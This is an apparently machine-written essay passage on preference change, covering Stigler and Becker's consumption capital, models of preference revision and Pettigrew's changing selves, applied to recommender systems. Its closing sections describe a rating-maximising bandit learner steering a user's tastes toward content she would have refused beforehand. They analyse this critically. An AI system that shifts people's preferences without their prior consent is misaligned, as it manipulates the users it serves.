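Dana refuses. She believes the forecast, but she doesn't care about the pleasures of an opera lover she has no wish to become. A friend drags her along anyway, and after the second evening she is glad. Dana ranked the jazz pair higher before and the opera pair higher afterwards, so no fixed ranking of the two pairs can represent her preferences at both times.

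A platform that chose the listeners' evenings would record a 0 and a 4 for each of them. Only the choices they make in advance distinguish them, and those choices are good evidence only if a listener knows what she is choosing. *Preference Discovery* cites research in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes, so a listener may refuse because she wrongly expects to keep hating opera. Impatience could also explain a refusal, but only if she valued tomorrow's enjoyment at less than a third of tonight's.

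How people are asked about their preferences can also affect their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on the wording of the options, or on whether they had to choose, rate or price them.

### Practice instead of a new taste

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. In their account, people combine recordings and concert tickets with time and skill to produce "music appreciation", and a stable utility function depends on the amount of appreciation, not directly on the recordings or tickets. Past listening builds up *consumption capital*, which makes each further hour of listening produce more appreciation. On this reading, Clara values appreciation the same throughout, but her first opera gives her nothing because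 she can't follow it, and her second gives her 4 because she can.

An hour of listening also builds skill, which makes later appreciation cheaper. The price of a unit of appreciation at age $j$ is

$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j,$$

where $w$ is the wage the listener could have earned in an hour, $MP_j$ is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and $A_j$ is the value of the time saved later. As skill grows, $MP_j$ rises and the price falls, so people consume more appreciation without any change in taste. Near the end of life, $A_j$ approaches zero because few years remain in which to use the skill. Stigler and Becker therefore expect music to be more habit-forming for the young.

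The theory also predicts when people will spend more hours on music. If we leave out $A_j$, doubling a listener's skill halves the price of appreciation. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, the listener then consumes four times as much appreciation and spends twice as many hours on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, appreciation rises by 41 percent and hours fall by 29 percent.

Heroin works the other way round. Past use reduces the stock of "euphoric capital", so each dose produces less euphoria. If the stock halves, the price of euphoria doubles. A user whose demand for euphoria has a price elasticity of 0.5 then consumes 29 percent less euphoria but needs 41 percent more heroin to produce it. With an elasticity of 2, the user would halve the dose. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted to heroin because their demand is insensitive to price, not the reverse.

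They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement makes people believe, correctly or not, that a product yields more of something they already want, such as prestige. On this view, a recommender that raises a listener's rating of a genre has added to the listener's knowledge or skill. The approach is appealing because it prevents economists from explaining a puzzling purchase by just saying that tastes have changed.

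A third reading is that the listener finds out what she liked all along. *Demand* (2011) mentions such "learning by consuming" theories alongside theories of consumption capital. Discovery can explain why someone starts to choose opera more often, but not why the same performance would get 0 on first hearing and 4 on the second.

### When the ranking itself moves

Other economists treated tastes as really changing. In 1971, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker let a consumer's tastes depend on recent consumption and looked for a long-run ranking underlying those tastes. Roughly, one way of living ranks above another if the consumer can move from the second to the first in steps, each an improvement by their tastes at the time. Robert Pollak objected that such a ranking describes where short-sighted people end up, which need not be where they want to be.

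The test is inconclusive in the steering example with items $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,2)$. A user who has seen only $a$ rates $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, so they would rate any mixture of the two below $a$ alone. A user who has seen only $b$ rates $b$ at 4 and $a$ at 0, so they would not start switching to the other item either.

Philosophers usually distinguish a change in what someone ultimately wants from a change in what they believe. A listener who hears that tonight's soprano is ill may switch from opera to jazz without any change in her tastes. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares three models of preference change. The first explains every change by new information, the second also lets prior beliefs change, and only the third lets fundamental desires change as well. Dana's case needs the third model, because she had all the information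 when she refused.

Dietrich and List (2011) point out that standard models of rational choice do not allow for genuine preference change. Their alternative, first set out in the working paper *A model of non-informational preference change* (2009), describes each option by several dimensions, only some of which matter to the person at any time. Before she goes to the opera, Dana might care only how easy the music is to follow, and so prefer jazz. If evenings at the opera make her care about drama as well, she can come to prefer opera, even though she has learned no new fact about either.

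When one preference changes, others may have to change too. Suppose Dana used to rank jazz above musicals and musicals above opera, and now ranks opera above jazz. She can stay consistent by moving opera to the top, or by putting musicals first, opera second and jazz last. Either way, she reverses two of her three old comparisons. Sven Ove Hansson's model of preference revision keeps as many old preferences as possible and lets an experience mark some options, here opera, as the ones to move first. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares this model with Bradley's and criticises Bradley's as unrealistic. Both models describe how the rest of a ranking adjusts to a change, but not what causes the first change. The mere-exposure rule supplies a cause but doesn't address whether the user would have agreed to it.

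Another argument that preferences themselves change is physical. Heroin alters the brain, and so does growing up. Since people's preferences depend on their brains, it would be surprising if all such changes left preferences fixed and affected only people's skill at satisfying them.

### Could any choice refute fixed tastes?

Gene Callahan complained on Mises Daily in 2001 that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". This is a fair criticism of the general thesis. If people choose between complete histories, each choice follows a different past and concerns different options, so no two choices can contradict each other. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* requires any good account to allow that people can actually violate the axioms of rational choice. Consumption capital makes the thesis even harder to contradict, because nobody observes it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia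 of Philosophy notes that the household production functions these theories rely on are very difficult to determine.

A defender of fixed preferences could even explain Dana's case. Perhaps she gets satisfaction from being a jazz person, and the opera destroys it. Explaining why she is later glad then takes a further assumption, such as that opera lovers gain a different kind of distinction. These assumptions may be no less ad hoc than a change in taste, as Bradley has objected. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They call it "trivial" because it only asks economists to apply standard economic logic as far as possible, but they also call it a demanding challenge.

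Some versions of the thesis can fail. Stigler and Becker say that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply that people don't discount the future. Anyone who correctly expects ratings of 0 and 4 should then prefer the opera pair, by 4 to 2, so Dana would be a counterexample if Dana knew the ratings in advance.

In 1977, Stigler and Becker assumed fixed tastes and expected a tax to have a relatively small effect on the use of a harmfully addictive good. Becker and Murphy's later model of rational addiction also assumes fixed tastes, but in that model a small permanent price rise can make a heavy user quit at once. Data on smokers could contradict either prediction without refuting fixed tastes in general.

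Auer formally tests one version, in which utility depends only on the characteristics of the cereal consumed in this period and the last. The paper derives the exact conditions that a household's prices and purchases must meet. A household fails the test if no set of values for sugar, sodium and the other characteristics fits the prices, or if no single utility function fits the purchases given those values. The first condition sharply reduced the share of households that the model could explain, although many of the violations were small in money terms. Data can therefore reject a fixed preference with a memory of one period. The theory becomes unfalsifiable when the theorist may lengthen the memory or add a new satisfaction after seeing the data.

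### Adding a rating from before to a rating from after

The opera pair beats the jazz pair by 4 to 2 only if a point on the second evening is worth as much as a point on the first. Suppose opera makes Dana rate more generously, so that each point she gives afterwards is worth only $k$ of an earlier point. The opera pair is then worth $4k$, which beats 2 only if $k$ is above one half. Her ratings are 0 and 4 whatever $k$ is, so we can't work out $k$ from them.

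Ordinary utility theory doesn't give a value for $k$. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change their choices, so each self's choices don't determine the scale of its utilities. If tastes are fixed, the earlier and later ratings come from one function with one scale, and adding them makes sense if they measure that function. If tastes changed, adding the ratings needs a separate justification.

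Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers several ways to put different selves on a common scale. One is the Zero-One Rule, which gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. This rule reverses the result of the steering example. Always showing $a$ now gives 1 per round. A user who sees only $b$ still prefers $a$ for the first three rounds, so $b$ gives 0, 0, 0 and then 1 forever. Showing only $b$ is therefore three points behind from the third round on. In raw ratings it was ahead from the seventh round, but only because those ratings count the new self's 4 as four times the old self's 1.

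A drawback of the rule is that nobody can love opera more than they ever loved jazz. Another approach is to find outcomes that both selves value equally. Suppose that an evening at home and a dinner with friends mean as much to Dana after the opera as before. If she used to rate them 0 and 1 and now rates them 0 and 4, her new ratings have to be divided by 4 to match the old scale. Her second opera is then worth 1, and the jazz pair comes out ahead, 2 to 1. But the researcher has to assume that the value of these two evenings stayed the same while her other tastes changed.

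### Which models describe which kind of change

One useful clue is whether a model preserves the user's initial preference. In rebounding bandits, the base reward $b$ is constant, and rest brings the reward back to it. Under the mere-exposure rule with $\gamma = 0.1$, the initial preference loses a tenth of its remaining weight at every exposure. After 22 exposures, less than a tenth of the original weight is left, and nothing in the model restores it.

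| Model | What happens to the starting preference | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Departing users | Never changes | Fixed tastes |
| Recovering, last-switch and rebounding arms | Returns with rest | Fixed tastes, with satiation |
| Hedonic adaptation | Returns to a baseline | Fixed tastes, with temporary departures |
| Rational addiction | Utility function stays fixed by assumption | Fixed tastes, with a stock that can do harm |
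| Arms that wear out for good | Never returns | Ambiguous: an exhausted joke or a lost interest |
| Arms that improve with use | Never returns | Ambiguous: skill or an acquired taste |
| Mere exposure | Fades away | Changed tastes |

Whether these models seem to describe changing or fixed preferences depends on the stories that come with the equations. The equations for satiation and mere exposure differ mainly in whether repetition lowers or raises the reward. Satiation seems a clear case of fixed tastes because almost anyone would agree in advance that a favourite song should get a rest. Mere exposure seems a clear case of changing tastes because it can make someone enjoy what they would have refused.

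Each row of the table is uncertain. A listener who knows that repetition will make a dull song pleasant may want the repetition, and mere exposure would then be an investment like Clara's. Curmei and colleagues also acknowledge that their models give users preferences even for content they have never seen. If people form a preference only when they encounter an item, exposure may have no earlier ranking to change.

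### Judging a policy that moves people

A listener who tires of hearing the same genre can be described either way with little consequence. Alternating between genres gives the listener more enjoyment, and they would choose it both before and after listening. The distinction matters when a policy leaves the user with different tastes. Economics has largely ignored this case, according to *What to Do about Preference Change?* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024).

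Kanwal and Tran propose treating people's preferences as states that an AI system influences, and judging the system by how those states develop over time. They distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary wants to goals, identity and values. Dana's refusal might come from her identity, while a rating records how much she enjoyed the evening. In the steering example, tracking the user's taste gives each policy three long-run scores per round.

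| Policy | Judged by the starting taste | Judged by the taste after always seeing $b$ | Judged by the taste at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always $b$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A bandit learner that maximises ratings uses only the last column. If the user is like Clara, that column measures what she wanted all along, so moving her to $b$ helps her. If she is like Dana, the learner favours a policy that changes her preferences, even though she would have objected to it beforehand.

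Asking users afterwards doesn't solve this. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it steers would judge themselves better off as a result. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. The new parent bonds with the child and is glad, so the nudge passes, even though it produced the gladness. Any steering that ends in high ratings would probably pass in the same way.

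Pettigrew's own proposal is to choose on behalf of all one's selves, using a weighted average of their values. Suppose Dana's present self gives the opera pair 0, her later self would give it 4, and both give the jazz pair 2. If the present self has weight $w$, opera is the better choice when

$$4(1-w) > 2,$$

so when $w$ is below one half. If a later point is worth only $k$ earlier ones, both of the later self's values shrink by that factor, and $w$ has to be below $k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1/4$, opera is the better choice only if $w$ is below 0.2. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short summary of the book, Pettigrew compares the claims of other selves to a moral duty to other people, and allows the present self a bit more weight.

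A platform that maximises later ratings in effect sets $w$ to 0, and one that acts only on consent in advance sets it to 1. Requiring consent would rule out converting Dana, but it could still allow people's tastes to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values only serious things and wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. Spending time with a light-hearted friend would change his ranking, and he would agree to that now.
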